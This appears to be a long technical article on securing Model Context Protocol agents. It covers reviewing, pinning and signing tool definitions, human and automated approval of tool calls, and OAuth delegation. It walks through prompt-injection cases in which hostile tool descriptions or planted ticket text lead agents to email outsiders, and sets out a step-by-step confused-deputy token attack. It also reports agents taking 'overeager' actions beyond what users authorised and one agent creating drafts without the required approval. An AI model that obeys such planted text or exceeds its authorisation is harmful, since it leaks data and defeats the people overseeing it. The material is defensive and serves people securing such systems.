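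The low figures also need careful interpretation. In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 produced text identifying the attack as a prompt injection but made the harmful call anyway. Claude Fable 5's 0.4 percent excludes trials that ended in errors, many of them because the provider's content filter stopped the request. If every error counted as a successful attack, its rate would be 13.5 percent, although a blocked request seems closer to a successful defence. An attacker can also choose wording that works against a particular model instead of relying on an average scenario, and the host will then present that wording to the model in request after request.

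### Who should check the definitions

Shaikh and Montaruli made five disclosures to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of LangChain, the most downloaded framework in the study, replied that their library should pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and that its AutoGen documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. The maintainers of the MCP development kit replied to the report on definition changes that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls".

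Each reply has some merit. A library that silently rewrote descriptions would cause faults that are hard to trace, and it makes no sense to rely on a hostile server to announce its own changes. But Microsoft's answer treats trust as settled at installation, and a later change exploits that. Someone reviewing calls may notice a strange recipient but won't see that a translation tool's description changed the night before. In practice, whoever builds or deploys the host has to check the descriptions.

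### Reviewing definitions as code

The simplest defence is to treat a tool definition like source code from outside the company. An engineer fetches the server's tool list, saves it in version control and has a colleague read it before the agent may use the tools. When the definitions change, the colleague compares the old and new text in version control.

The review has to cover every field the model might receive, including annotations, which look like true-or-false flags. Attacks that put text into annotations succeeded in 24.3 percent of Shaikh and Montaruli's trials. The reviewer also needs to see the raw characters. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* page describes terminal control codes that hide part of a description from a person while leaving it in the model's input.

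The engineer should also fetch the list with the same kind of credentials the agent will use. A server may return different tools depending on the caller's authorization, so an administrator's list may not match the employee's.

The reviewer mainly has to judge whether the text describes its own tool or is meant to control something else. This isn't always clear, because legitimate definitions mention other tools too. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple automatic scanner that looked for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine only advised using a neighbouring tool. The scanner missed hostile text in other languages and text phrased as company policy. A human reader could catch some of that, at least in languages they know. Automatic scanning, which gateways also perform, is better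 as an aid to human review than as a replacement for it.

### Pinning a definition with a hash

Nobody can reread every tool definition each time the host fetches it, but software can check whether the text has changed since someone approved it. It does this by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the text. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing even one character gives a different hash, and no known method can find another text with the same hash. Storing the hash at approval and requiring every later fetch to match it is called pinning.

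The check needs only a few lines of Python:

```python
import hashlib, json

def fingerprint(definition):
    text = json.dumps(definition, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()

def is_approved(server_id, definition, approved):
    key = (server_id, definition["name"])
    return approved.get(key) == fingerprint(definition)
```

The first function writes the whole definition in a fixed order and calculates its fingerprint. The fixed order keeps a harmless rearrangement of fields from raising an alarm. The second function compares the result with the fingerprint the company stored for this tool. The company assigns `server_id` itself because it can't rely on the name a server gives itself. A new tool has no stored fingerprint, so it fails the check. This matters because an added tool can interfere with existing ones just as a changed tool can.

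The host runs the check each time it receives a tool list, before any of the text enters the model's context. For `read_ticket`, the results might look like this, with invented and shortened fingerprints:

| Situation | Definition received | What the server does | Stored | Calculated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | The approved text | Returns the ticket | `7c1e` | `7c1e` | Allowed |
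| Definition changed after approval | The approved text plus a hostile sentence | Returns the ticket | `7c1e` | `b902` | Blocked |
| Definition bad from the start | The hostile sentence was there at approval | Returns the ticket | `b902` | `b902` | Allowed |
| Behaviour changed | The approved text | Returns the ticket and copies it to an outsider | `7c1e` | `7c1e` | Allowed |

The check catches the changed definition without recognising the added sentence as hostile, so it works equally well if the sentence is in Chinese or hidden in an argument's description. But if the definition was bad from the start, the company has pinned a malicious definition, and the host confirms only that nobody has altered it. In the last row, the definition is still word for word what the reviewer approved, but the server's program has changed, and the fingerprint doesn't cover the program.

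Shaikh and Montaruli propose hashing each tool's description and schema. Their result for annotations is a reason to hash those too, and the code above does so by hashing the complete definition. This still leaves a small gap, because a definition may refer to an icon by its web address, and the publisher can replace the image at that address without changing the hash.

Trail of Bits has built pinning into an open-source program called mcp-context-protector. According to Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), the program sits between an existing host and server, so neither needs modification. It pins the server's general instructions as well as its tool descriptions, and a person has to approve updates. The weakness of this approach, known as trust on first use, is that the program can only compare later versions with whatever it accepted first.

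Pinning also causes extra work, because the host blocks a changed tool until someone approves the new text, even if the publisher only corrected a spelling mistake. With many servers and frequent updates, people will be tempted to approve changes without reading them, as they are with consent prompts. A company can reduce this temptation by showing the reviewer only the changed words and by connecting fewer servers.

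### Signatures and descriptions the company writes itself

A digital signature can help at first contact, when the host has no earlier hash to compare with. The publisher signs each definition with a private key, and the host checks the signature with the matching public key, which it gets from somewhere other than the server. If the check succeeds, the definition came from the holder of the private key and hasn't changed since it was signed. Someone who breaks into the server but doesn't have the private key can't produce a new definition that passes the check.

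But a publisher who turns hostile can sign the hostile version too, and the host will accept it as an authentic update, so signing doesn't replace pinning. The company still needs to approve a particular version, or it can sign the versions its reviewers accept itself and have all its hosts require that signature.

The July 2026 specification doesn't list a signature among the fields of a tool definition. Trail of Bits lists a proposed extension, the Extended Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), that would add signatures based on the OAuth authorization standard. Shaikh and Montaruli describe ETDI as a defence against definition changes. Until the protocol includes something similar, publishers and hosts have to agree on their own arrangements.

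A company can also replace the publisher's description with its own, since the protocol doesn't require a host to show the model the server's wording. An engineer can read the definition, test the tool and write a new description of it and its arguments. The host then puts the company's text into the context and uses the server's definition only to form valid calls. For the translation tool, the new description might be "Translate a text into the language given". As long as nobody copied the hostile sentence about email into the new description, it never reaches the model, even if the engineer didn't recognise it as an attack.

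Replacing a server's tool descriptions with the company's own removes more of the risk than reviewing, pinning or signing them, because it also works against many definitions that were bad from the start. The company should still pin the server's original, since a change there may mean that its own description is out of date. It also has to check the names of tools and arguments and any lists of permitted values, which can also contain text from the server. Rewriting the descriptions for a server with 40 tools takes time, and a careless description will make the agent choose tools badly. The approach seems most worthwhile for agents that can send data out or change records, and whose complete set of definitions is small enough to maintain. The set has to be complete because rewriting only an email tool's description would not help if a translation server's text still went into the same context.

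The server continues to receive the arguments of every call and to write the results, and the company's description has no effect on those.

### What cached tool lists change

The July 2026 revision requires every tool list to include a lifetime and a scope for caching, like the five minutes and `"private"` in the ticket server's answer. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) defines the lifetime as a hint about freshness, and the server may change its tools before that time is up. A cached list is therefore not pinned, even though its text stays the same for a while.

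Suppose the host fetches the ticket server's list at 9:00 and the server changes a definition at 9:02. The agent may keep using the old text until the cached copy expires at 9:05. The next time the host needs the list, it fetches the new one, and the changed definition enters the context. Caching delays the change by about three minutes but does not check the new definition. If the host has subscribed to change notices, a hostile server can shorten the delay by sending one, which makes the cached copy stale immediately.

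A server could also announce a very long lifetime. McCaffrey (2026) considers the security risk minimal in *SEP-2549*, the proposal that introduced caching, because clients may ignore the hint and fetch the list again. That seems right for a careful client, but one that always follows the hint may keep using a poisoned copy until it expires, even after an honest publisher has found and removed the hostile sentence. A host can avoid this by setting its own upper limit on the lifetime.

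The scope affects how far a bad definition spreads. If the server marks a list `"public"`, a shared gateway may store one copy and give it to any user, even if the original request required a login. A poisoned copy would then reach everyone behind that gateway. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python development kit marks results as private with a lifetime of zero unless the developer chooses otherwise.

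Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records another change in the same revision that helps with pinning: tool lists no longer vary between connections. With the same credentials, a reviewer and an agent should now receive the same definitions, apart from genuine updates. A hostile server can ignore this rule, so the comparison has to use the list the host received, and the host should make it before caching the list. A gateway that keeps a public list for many users can check it once for all of them, provided it repeats the check after every new fetch.

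## Human approval of tool calls

An agent can misuse a tool even after a reviewer has read and pinned its definition, because the model chooses new arguments for every call. The host can hold each call until a person approves it, as the MCP specification recommends. How much this protects that person depends on what the host shows them, how much the approval covers and how long it lasts.

### What one click covers

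Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has a fairly typical approval prompt. An example in Anthropic's documentation shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, `npm test`, and a line stating that the command requires approval. The user can refuse, approve the command once, or approve it and stop further prompts for `npm test *`, where the asterisk covers anything that follows. If she chooses the last option, Claude Code saves a rule in the project's settings that applies to every later session in that project. Permission to edit files, which she grants with a similar click, ends with the session.

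Approvals differ in scope as well as duration:

| What the user approves | What the host may then do | What leads to a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A server | Connect to it and give the model its tool definitions | Often nothing, even if the tools change |
| One call | Send this call with these arguments | The next call |
| A tool or a pattern of commands | Send any call that fits | A call that doesn't fit, or someone deleting the rule |
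| A session | Send the calls that the session's setting covers | A new session |

Whatever the scope, the user's view may omit some of what the model receives.

Suppose the support agent has drafted a reply to the customer in ticket 4812. The host shows the employee the recipient and the text. She checks both and clicks "Always allow", because she expects to send many such replies. A simple host might store her answer like this:

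```json
{ "server": "email", "tool": "send_email", "decision": "allow" }
```

She read one message to one customer, but the rule doesn't specify a recipient, text or expiry date. Three weeks later, a stranger plants an instruction in another ticket, and the model calls `send_email` with an outside address. The host finds the rule and sends the call without asking for approval, so nobody checks the recipient, even though the company nominally still has an approval step.

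A narrower rule would have caught this. ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), reuses an approval only within specified limits on the tool and its arguments. With such limits, the employee's rule could cover only replies to the customer's address on the ticket's file, and the host would ask her about any other recipient.

How long a permission lasts isn't always clear from the interface. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, new sessions started without the old permissions, but reopened sessions still had them. The study found no way to permanently revoke a folder permission within the app.

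A server can also change after the user approves it. The NSA found that a server can often gain capabilities without a new approval prompt. In one demonstration the agency cites, a server presented a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use, which led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. A host that pins definitions could ask for approval again when the text changes.

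Sometimes the approval prompt comes too late. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering post from Anthropic, describes three reported vulnerabilities in which code ran before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and ran a command that an attacker had put in them. Anthropic now delays reading such settings until the user has answered.

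### What the approval figures measure

In the same post, Anthropic reports that users approved roughly 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. The figure comes from usage data that the program sends back. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97 percent and suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex.

Users may well approve tool calls carelessly, but the approval rate can't show whether they do. Suppose 1,000 prompts include 5 dangerous calls and 65 that are merely unhelpful. A careful user refuses those 70 and approves 93 percent. A careless user who approves all 5 dangerous calls and refuses 70 others because they look slow also approves 93 percent. Telemetry records each decision but not whether it was correct.

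Anthropic adds that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. The plan rejections show that users don't approve everything they see. The gap between the two rates is weaker evidence that they neglect permission prompts, because a plan is longer than a command and gives them more to disagree with.

By June 2026, 62 percent of users had at some point either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Some of those users may have been working in a sandbox, where this is reasonable. Anthropic's usage data also showed that experienced users approved calls automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupted the agent more, so some of them had switched from checking each step to watching the whole job.

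Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code allows changes inside the project folder and blocks network access by default. According to Anthropic's post, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 percent. The post doesn't explain how Anthropic measured this or whether it compared similar work with and without the sandbox. The figure also doesn't measure whether users judged the remaining prompts any better.

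### Whether people catch a bad call

To test whether people notice dangerous tool calls, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated approver blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

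The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a file was deleted. Anthropic also published the result while announcing that automated approval would become the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. Low stakes don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. However, testers who clicked quickly may have reached more prompts, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

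People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Each of 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group decided whether to allow each action. For a second group, a language model let 8 actions through and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went beyond the task. Participants in the third group first set their own rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

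| | Decided on every action | Model filtered first | Set own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Share of all overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the overreach actions they were asked about. Selection partly explains this approval rate, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category received no prompts about it. But the total blocked includes actions stopped by "never" rules, and it was still lower than in the other groups.

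Yan's sessions took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or data. Yan also added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended. Some of the overreach was also mild. For example, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would consider a security failure.

The gap between 59.6 and 13.6 percent probably has several causes. Yan's participants read plain descriptions, while Anthropic's testers read commands. Overreach also made up more than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day, whereas Anthropic planted a single bad command in a long run of ordinary ones. A support employee would read plain language, as Yan's participants did, but would see bad calls about as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, or even more rarely.

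### Automated approvers

An automated approver is software, often another language model, that allows or blocks tool calls in the user's place. Anthropic introduced one for Claude Code in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which file reads and edits inside the project folder skip the approval check. For most other calls, a fast filter makes a first decision, and a slower stage reconsiders only the calls the filter would block. The approver receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results, so a sentence planted in ticket 4812 never reaches it directly. But the approver also can't check whether the agent found an email address in the customer database or in the planted sentence.

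Anthropic's widely quoted figure of about 17 percent is the share of overeager actions that got past this approver. In an overeager action, the agent is trying to help but exceeds what the user authorised, for example by deleting shared copies of code when asked to clean up old branches. The figure is based on 52 real cases in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Seventeen percent of 52 is nine actions, and with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 percent. Some cases were included only because a person refused them, so the set can't show whether the approver does better than people.

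Anthropic could have had fewer misses by accepting more interruptions. The fast filter alone missed 6.6 percent of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary calls. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. It could make the same mistake with the employee's "Please check and reply" if the model goes on to issue a refund.

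Outside tests of the approver had mixed results. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models with the approver on. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models without the approver was 0.09 percent, so the approver had almost no successful attacks to stop. Apollo Research, a safety company, built attacks to find the approver's weaknesses. The approver missed 12 percent of them at first, and 7 percent after Anthropic gave the approver more information about the environment it was protecting.

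A user should at least know when software approves a tool call for her. Michael and Roesner set Claude's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval" and found that Claude created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic.

### Confirmation requested during a call

The `input_required` answer, with which a server pauses a call to question the user, came with the July 2026 revision of MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out the procedure. Suppose the email server receives a message for an address that isn't in the company's customer list. It can answer:

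```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_send": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "This address is not in your customer list. Send anyway?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "confirm": { "type": "boolean" } },
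            "required": ["confirm"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "protected-state"
  }
}
```

The client asks the employee the question, then sends the original call again under a new `id`, with her answer and an exact copy of `requestState`. That string lets any instance of the server resume the work without having stored anything. Because the string passes through the client, the server must assume an attacker may have altered it. The specification recommends that the string include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the request, all protected against tampering. If the recipient changed between the question and the retry, the digest would no longer match, and the server should reject the call.

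If a confirmation question comes after the host has let the call through, the employee can catch a model's mistake even after clicking "Always allow". In the Model Context Protocol release announcement, the database company Supabase gives two uses for such questions: confirming the cost of a new project and a query that would delete data.

A confirmation requested by a server offers no protection against that server. When it asks, the server already has the call and all its arguments, including the text of the email. A hostile operator can copy them before asking, skip the question, word it misleadingly or ignore a "no". The Model Context Protocol requires clients to make clear which server is asking and forbids servers from using forms to request passwords or payment credentials. The first rule helps the employee if her host is honest, but a hostile server can break the second.

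An honest server can't be certain that a person answered, either, because the specification allows the client to gather the information from the user "or other sources". A host that always fills in "accept" sends the same JSON as one that asks the user. To protect against a server, the host has to ask the employee for approval before its client sends the call, using wording that the server didn't write.

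### Every call or only the consequential ones

The main advantage of approving every call is that nobody has to predict which ones will be dangerous. This works for an agent that makes a few calls a day on important systems, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. But the support agent makes about three calls per ticket. If the host asked about each one, the employee would reach her fiftieth prompt during the seventeenth ticket, and most of the prompts would be for lookups.

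The alternative is to ask only about calls with serious consequences. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners cared about whether an action matched their request and whether they could undo it, as well as whether the agent had permission. By those criteria, the support agent could read a ticket and look up that customer's payments without approval. The host would ask before the agent issued a refund or emailed any address other than the customer's. It would have to examine the call's arguments, because the agent uses the same `send_email` tool for every recipient.

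Someone also has to decide which tools are consequential. Yan tested a language model that sorted tools by their names, descriptions and input schemas. It failed to stop 14 percent of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked, even though none of the descriptions were deliberately misleading. If there are only three servers, an engineer should probably sort their tools by hand.

Showing people fewer prompts may not make them more careful with the rest. In Yan's experiment, the model's filter cut the prompts from 18 to 10 without removing any of the overreach actions, yet participants approved slightly more of those actions than those who saw all 18 prompts. Eleven minutes may have been too short for fatigue to matter. Still, a company shouldn't rely on fewer prompts alone if the remaining ones are hard to judge. The prompt for an unusual email should include the full address and text,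 and a note that the recipient isn't the customer.

For an agent that makes many calls, asking a person to approve only the consequential ones seems the better default. The calls that run without a prompt then need limits that don't depend on anyone's attention, such as a sandbox. The consequential calls need a rule that a tired employee can't switch off. Claude Code offers one such rule. According to Anthropic, if an organisation sets a connected tool to "ask" and the setting reaches the session, no mode approves the tool's calls automatically, not even the mode that bypasses other checks.

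When an agent runs overnight, the host can save consequential calls as drafts until morning or refuse them. Claude Code's automated approver hands over to the user after it blocks three calls in a row or twenty in a session. If there is no interface for asking the user at that point, it ends the run.

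## Credentials and delegated authority

After the host lets a call through, the server usually checks a credential sent with it, such as a key or token, to determine whether to carry it out. The database server in the support example will return a customer's payments if the credential permits it. Whether it should do so depends on whose permissions the credential carries.

### Whose authority a call carries

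Many companies give programs service accounts, which belong to software instead of a person. If every employee's agent queries the customer database through one shared service account, that account needs access to every record any of them might need. A trainee can then ask the agent for records she couldn't open herself. The database can't block her request, because it receives the same account name no matter who typed the request, and its log attributes every query to that name.

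An agent can also have its own account. The company can give it narrower permissions than any employee has, for example letting it read payments but not issue refunds, and the log records its queries separately from those of other programs. This suits an agent that runs overnight, when nobody is there to sign in. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, a page for Python developers, describes using a pre-shared secret in place of a person. But a trainee can still get around her own limits, because anyone who can instruct the agent can use its permissions.

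Delegation avoids this. The employee signs in and allows the host to act for her, so the agent can reach no more than she can, and the server can log her name. But an experienced employee may be able to open every customer's record, while ticket 4812 requires only one. Delegation still seems better for an agent that works for one person at a time, provided the company limits how much access the employee delegates.

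### From sign-in to a database query

OAuth is a standard that lets a person approve an application's limited access to a service, such as permission to read her calendar, without giving the application her password. The application receives an access token, a string that it presents with each request. A token has scopes, which are named permissions such as `customers:read`, an audience, which is the server that should accept it, and usually an expiry time. These limits matter because MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

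Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how a client gets a token for a remote server. When the support agent first needs the customer database, the steps are:

1. The client sends its request without a token. The database server refuses with HTTP status 401 and should name the scope the request needs, here `customers:read`.
2. The client fetches a document from the database server that identifies its authorization server, which issues the tokens.
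3. The client creates a one-time secret and opens the employee's browser at the authorization server. It sends along a value derived from the secret, the scope and the address of the database server.
4. The employee signs in and approves. The authorization server sends her browser back to the client with a code.
5. The client checks which authorization server the code came from, then exchanges the code and its secret for an access token. Someone who had intercepted only the code couldn't redeem it.
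6. The client repeats the request with the token in an HTTP header, and attaches the token to every later request as well.

The model never needs to see the token, because the client adds it after the model has written the call. In a well-built host, a planted instruction can't easily steal the token. But an attacker may not need to steal it, since the client will attach the token to any call the instruction leads the model to write.

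In step 2, the client fetches addresses that the server supplies, so a hostile server can send it to an address inside the company's network, such as the internal service that gives a cloud provider's machines their credentials. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires clients that run on servers to consider this risk, and recommends that they block private addresses and check redirects.

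Tokens come in different formats. If this one is readable, the database server might find these fields in it:

| Field | Example value | What the database server can check |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The company's authorization server | Whether it accepts tokens from this issuer |
| `aud` | The database server | Whether the token is for this server |
| `sub` | Employee 207 | Which records this person may see |
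| `client_id` | SupportDesk | Whether this application may connect |
| `scope` | `customers:read` | Whether the call needs any other permission |
| `exp` | 10:00 | Whether the token has expired |

If the checks succeed, the server looks up the payments without passing on the employee's token. In a common arrangement, it connects to the database with a service account, so the database can't apply her permissions. The server itself has to withhold records that employee 207 isn't allowed to see. It also has to log her identity with each query, because the database's own log will contain only the service account.

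If the agent later tries to issue a refund, the server should return status 403 and name the missing scope, such as `refunds:write`. The client can then ask the employee for a token with more permissions, which the specification calls step-up authorization. The specification recommends that the client also request the earlier scopes again so that she doesn't lose them. Unless the server sets narrower limits, the new token covers refunds on every later ticket until it expires, much as "Always allow" covered every later email.

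A client may also receive a refresh token, which lets it get new access tokens without the employee. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that refresh tokens are more important with agents because agents can continue operating long after the user's first interaction. A refresh token also lets the agent keep the employee's authority after she has stopped watching what it does.

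### The confused deputy at a server that fronts another service

A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. In MCP, a server that passes requests on to another service can become a confused deputy.

Suppose the email server sends its messages through an outside mail provider. The provider knows the email server as a single application with one fixed identifier, whichever client is behind a request. The email server, for its part, lets new clients register themselves automatically, which OAuth calls dynamic client registration. The project's best-practices page describes how an attacker can take advantage of this combination:

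1. The employee connects SupportDesk in the normal way. The provider asks whether the email server may send mail for her, she agrees, and the provider stores a cookie in her browser so that it needn't ask again.
2. The attacker registers a client of his own with the email server and gives an address he controls as the place to send codes.
3. He sends the employee a link that starts a sign-in for his client, and she clicks it.
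4. The provider finds the cookie, recognises the email server's identifier and skips the consent screen.
5. The email server completes the sign-in and sends a code to the attacker's address. He redeems it for a token and can now send email as the employee.

The provider was right that the employee had approved the email server, but the server wrongly applied this approval to every client behind it, so the attacker didn't need to steal a password.

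The email server must therefore record each user's consent separately for each client, and check that record before it sends her browser to the provider. In the attack above, the employee would then see a page where she could approve or refuse an unfamiliar client's request to send mail for her. The page must name the client, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the code. The server must also reject any address that differs from the registered one.

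This restores the missing question, but the protection still depends on the employee reading it. An attacker can choose a reassuring name for his client. The newer registration method, Client ID Metadata Documents, makes this harder by using a web address as the client's identifier. The developer publishes the client's name and permitted return addresses there. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* describes a remaining weakness for desktop programs, which receive their codes on the user's machine. An attacker who can listen on that machine can present the real client's metadata address, and the employee will see the real client's name.

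The same document requires consent for each dynamically registered client, but a server should require it for every client, regardless of how the client registered. Authorization servers may accept a client's metadata document from any HTTPS address, including one an attacker controls.

### Token passthrough

Token passthrough means that a server accepts a token issued for another service and forwards it there. Suppose the company's billing service has an API, and an engineer builds an MCP server in front of it. Employees already have tokens for the billing service from an older application. The engineer lets the client send one of these tokens to the MCP server, which forwards it unchanged. The billing service accepts the token because it was issued for that service.

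Forwarding an employee's billing token through the MCP server takes little code, and the billing service still applies each employee's own permissions. But the MCP server has accepted the token without establishing that the caller should be using it there. Someone who stole a billing token elsewhere can use the server to reach billing data. If the billing service relies on the token to identify the calling application, its traffic limits and monitoring may no longer work properly. An attacker who breaks into the MCP server can also collect tokens that work directly at the billing service.

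Under the specification, the client must send the server only tokens from that server's own authorization server. The server must check that it is the token's audience, and must not accept or forward any other token. To reach another service, such as a billing service, the server needs a second token from that service's authorization server. A gateway can obtain the second token instead. Someone who steals the first token therefore can't use it at the billing service.

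The rule works best if the authorization server limits each token to the server the client names. A client must always name that server, but some authorization servers ignore this part of the request and may issue a token without a narrow audience. A server that follows the rule has to reject such a token unless it can confirm in some other way that the token is meant for it. The engineer will see what looks like a broken login, and removing the audience check would clear the error. A company should therefore test whether its authorization server supports audiences before its engineers build on it.

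### What the two failures do to the logs

Both failures make it harder to find out afterwards who did what:

| Case | Log of the MCP server | Log of the service behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delegated call | The employee, through SupportDesk | The employee, through the MCP server |
| Confused deputy | The employee, through a client she never approved | The employee, through the MCP server |
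| Token passthrough | Possibly no user or client, if the server can't read the token | The employee, apparently through the application that first obtained the token |

In the confused deputy case, an investigator who starts with the mail provider's log will conclude that the employee sent the emails. Only the email server's log can show that the calls came from another client, and only if its operator logs client identifiers. Token passthrough can leave a wrong entry in one log and an almost empty entry in the other. If the server uses a shared service account, the provider's log won't identify the employee even when nothing has gone wrong.

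According to a preview of the July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the protocol now standardizes the names of the fields that carry a trace. A single trace can therefore follow a tool call from the host through the client and server to whatever the server calls next. Investigators could use these traces to match entries across several logs. But a trace doesn't prove anyone's identity, and a hostile client can omit or fabricate it.

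### Authorization by revision

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, trace the protocol's authorization rules up to November 2025, and the project's own change lists cover the rest:

| Revision | What changed for authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authentication for remote servers |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1, with the one-time secret required and dynamic client registration recommended |
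| June 2025 | Clients must name the server they want a token for, and servers must check the audience |
| November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents become the recommended form of registration; servers can request extra scopes when a call needs them |
| July 2026 | Clients must check the issuer when a reply names one, and must keep credentials for different authorization servers apart; dynamic client registration is deprecated |

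Enterprise-managed authorization developed as an extension alongside these revisions. It first appeared as Cross App Access with the November 2025 update, according to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026). In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026) announced that it was stable on 18 June 2026.

Tabata notes that none of the 2026 changes is a new idea in OAuth. They address problems that become more common when one client deals with many servers and their authorization servers. For example, an attacker who runs one authorization server may try to make a client send him a code that an honest one issued. The one-time secret doesn't prevent this, because the client would send it to him along with the code. Comparing the issuer does, but the protocol only recommends that authorization servers include their name in the reply. If the honest server neither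 includes its name nor announces that it will, the client proceeds without the check. The project expects to make the name mandatory in a future revision.

Enterprise-managed authorization is an extension that lets a company, rather than each employee, decide which applications may connect to which servers. Normally each employee connects her own applications to each server. According to a draft from the IETF, the body that standardizes internet protocols, these connections are invisible to the company's identity provider, the service where employees sign in. With the extension, the employee signs in once. The client then asks the identity provider for a signed statement that this user, through this client, may reach this server. If company policy allows it, the client receives the statement and exchanges it for an access token.

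Administrators can then grant and withdraw access in one place, which is an improvement for a company with hundreds of employees. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* claims that withdrawal takes effect immediately across all clients. That should be true for new tokens, but the identity provider takes part only when the client obtains a token. A token issued before the withdrawal may therefore work until it expires, unless the server's authorization server cancels it. Short token lifetimes help here too, and the protocol recommends them but doesn't require them.

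Authorization is OPTIONAL in the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, as it was in the protocol's *Authorization* (2025). Remote servers that support authorization SHOULD follow the OAuth rules, so an operator who uses a permanent key instead doesn't violate any MUST on the authorization page. Local servers SHOULD NOT use this OAuth procedure. The enterprise extension is never active by default.

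Running servers also take time to adopt new rules. In January 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November one. Dynamic client registration will remain in use for some time because the project keeps it for authorization servers that don't yet support its replacement.

### What deployed servers use

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) is an early survey from Astrix, a company that sells credential management for AI agents. It reported that 88 percent of some 5,200 open-source servers needed credentials. About 53 percent relied on long-lived static keys or tokens, and 8.5 percent used OAuth.

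These percentages are uncertain. Astrix had a language model read each project's README file, the introduction written for users, and didn't check the code. The model couldn't determine the credential type for another 26.4 percent of servers, which make up the rest of the 88 percent. Even if every other classification was correct, the share using OAuth could be anywhere from 8.5 to about 35 percent. Skverer himself doubts the 88 percent. He also writes that about 30 percent of the downloaded repositories weren't real servers, so the percentages may be based on fewer than 4,000 servers. Astrix also had a commercial interest in the result, and published the survey together with a program that fetches keys from a secure store.

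A low share of OAuth in this survey also doesn't show that developers ignored the specification. Many open-source servers run locally, and the specification calls for local servers to take credentials from the environment. In the survey, 79 percent of the servers with API keys did so. Often the key is for a service that the server connects to. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that some of these services don't support OAuth, so the user has to give the server a key. The keys are still a risk because many of them sit in configuration files, where any program that can read the file can copy them. A copied key works until someone replaces it. A secure store keeps the key out of those files, but Skverer acknowledges that it doesn't narrow the key's permissions.

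Two independent studies from 2026 examined running servers instead of documentation. Zhou and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find candidates, contacted each one, and kept the 7,973 that answered as MCP servers. A manual check of 100 of these found one false match. *Exposed by Design* (August 2026) tested 414 servers that anyone could reach from the internet.

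| | Skverer | Zhou and colleagues | *Exposed by Design* |
|---|---|---|---|
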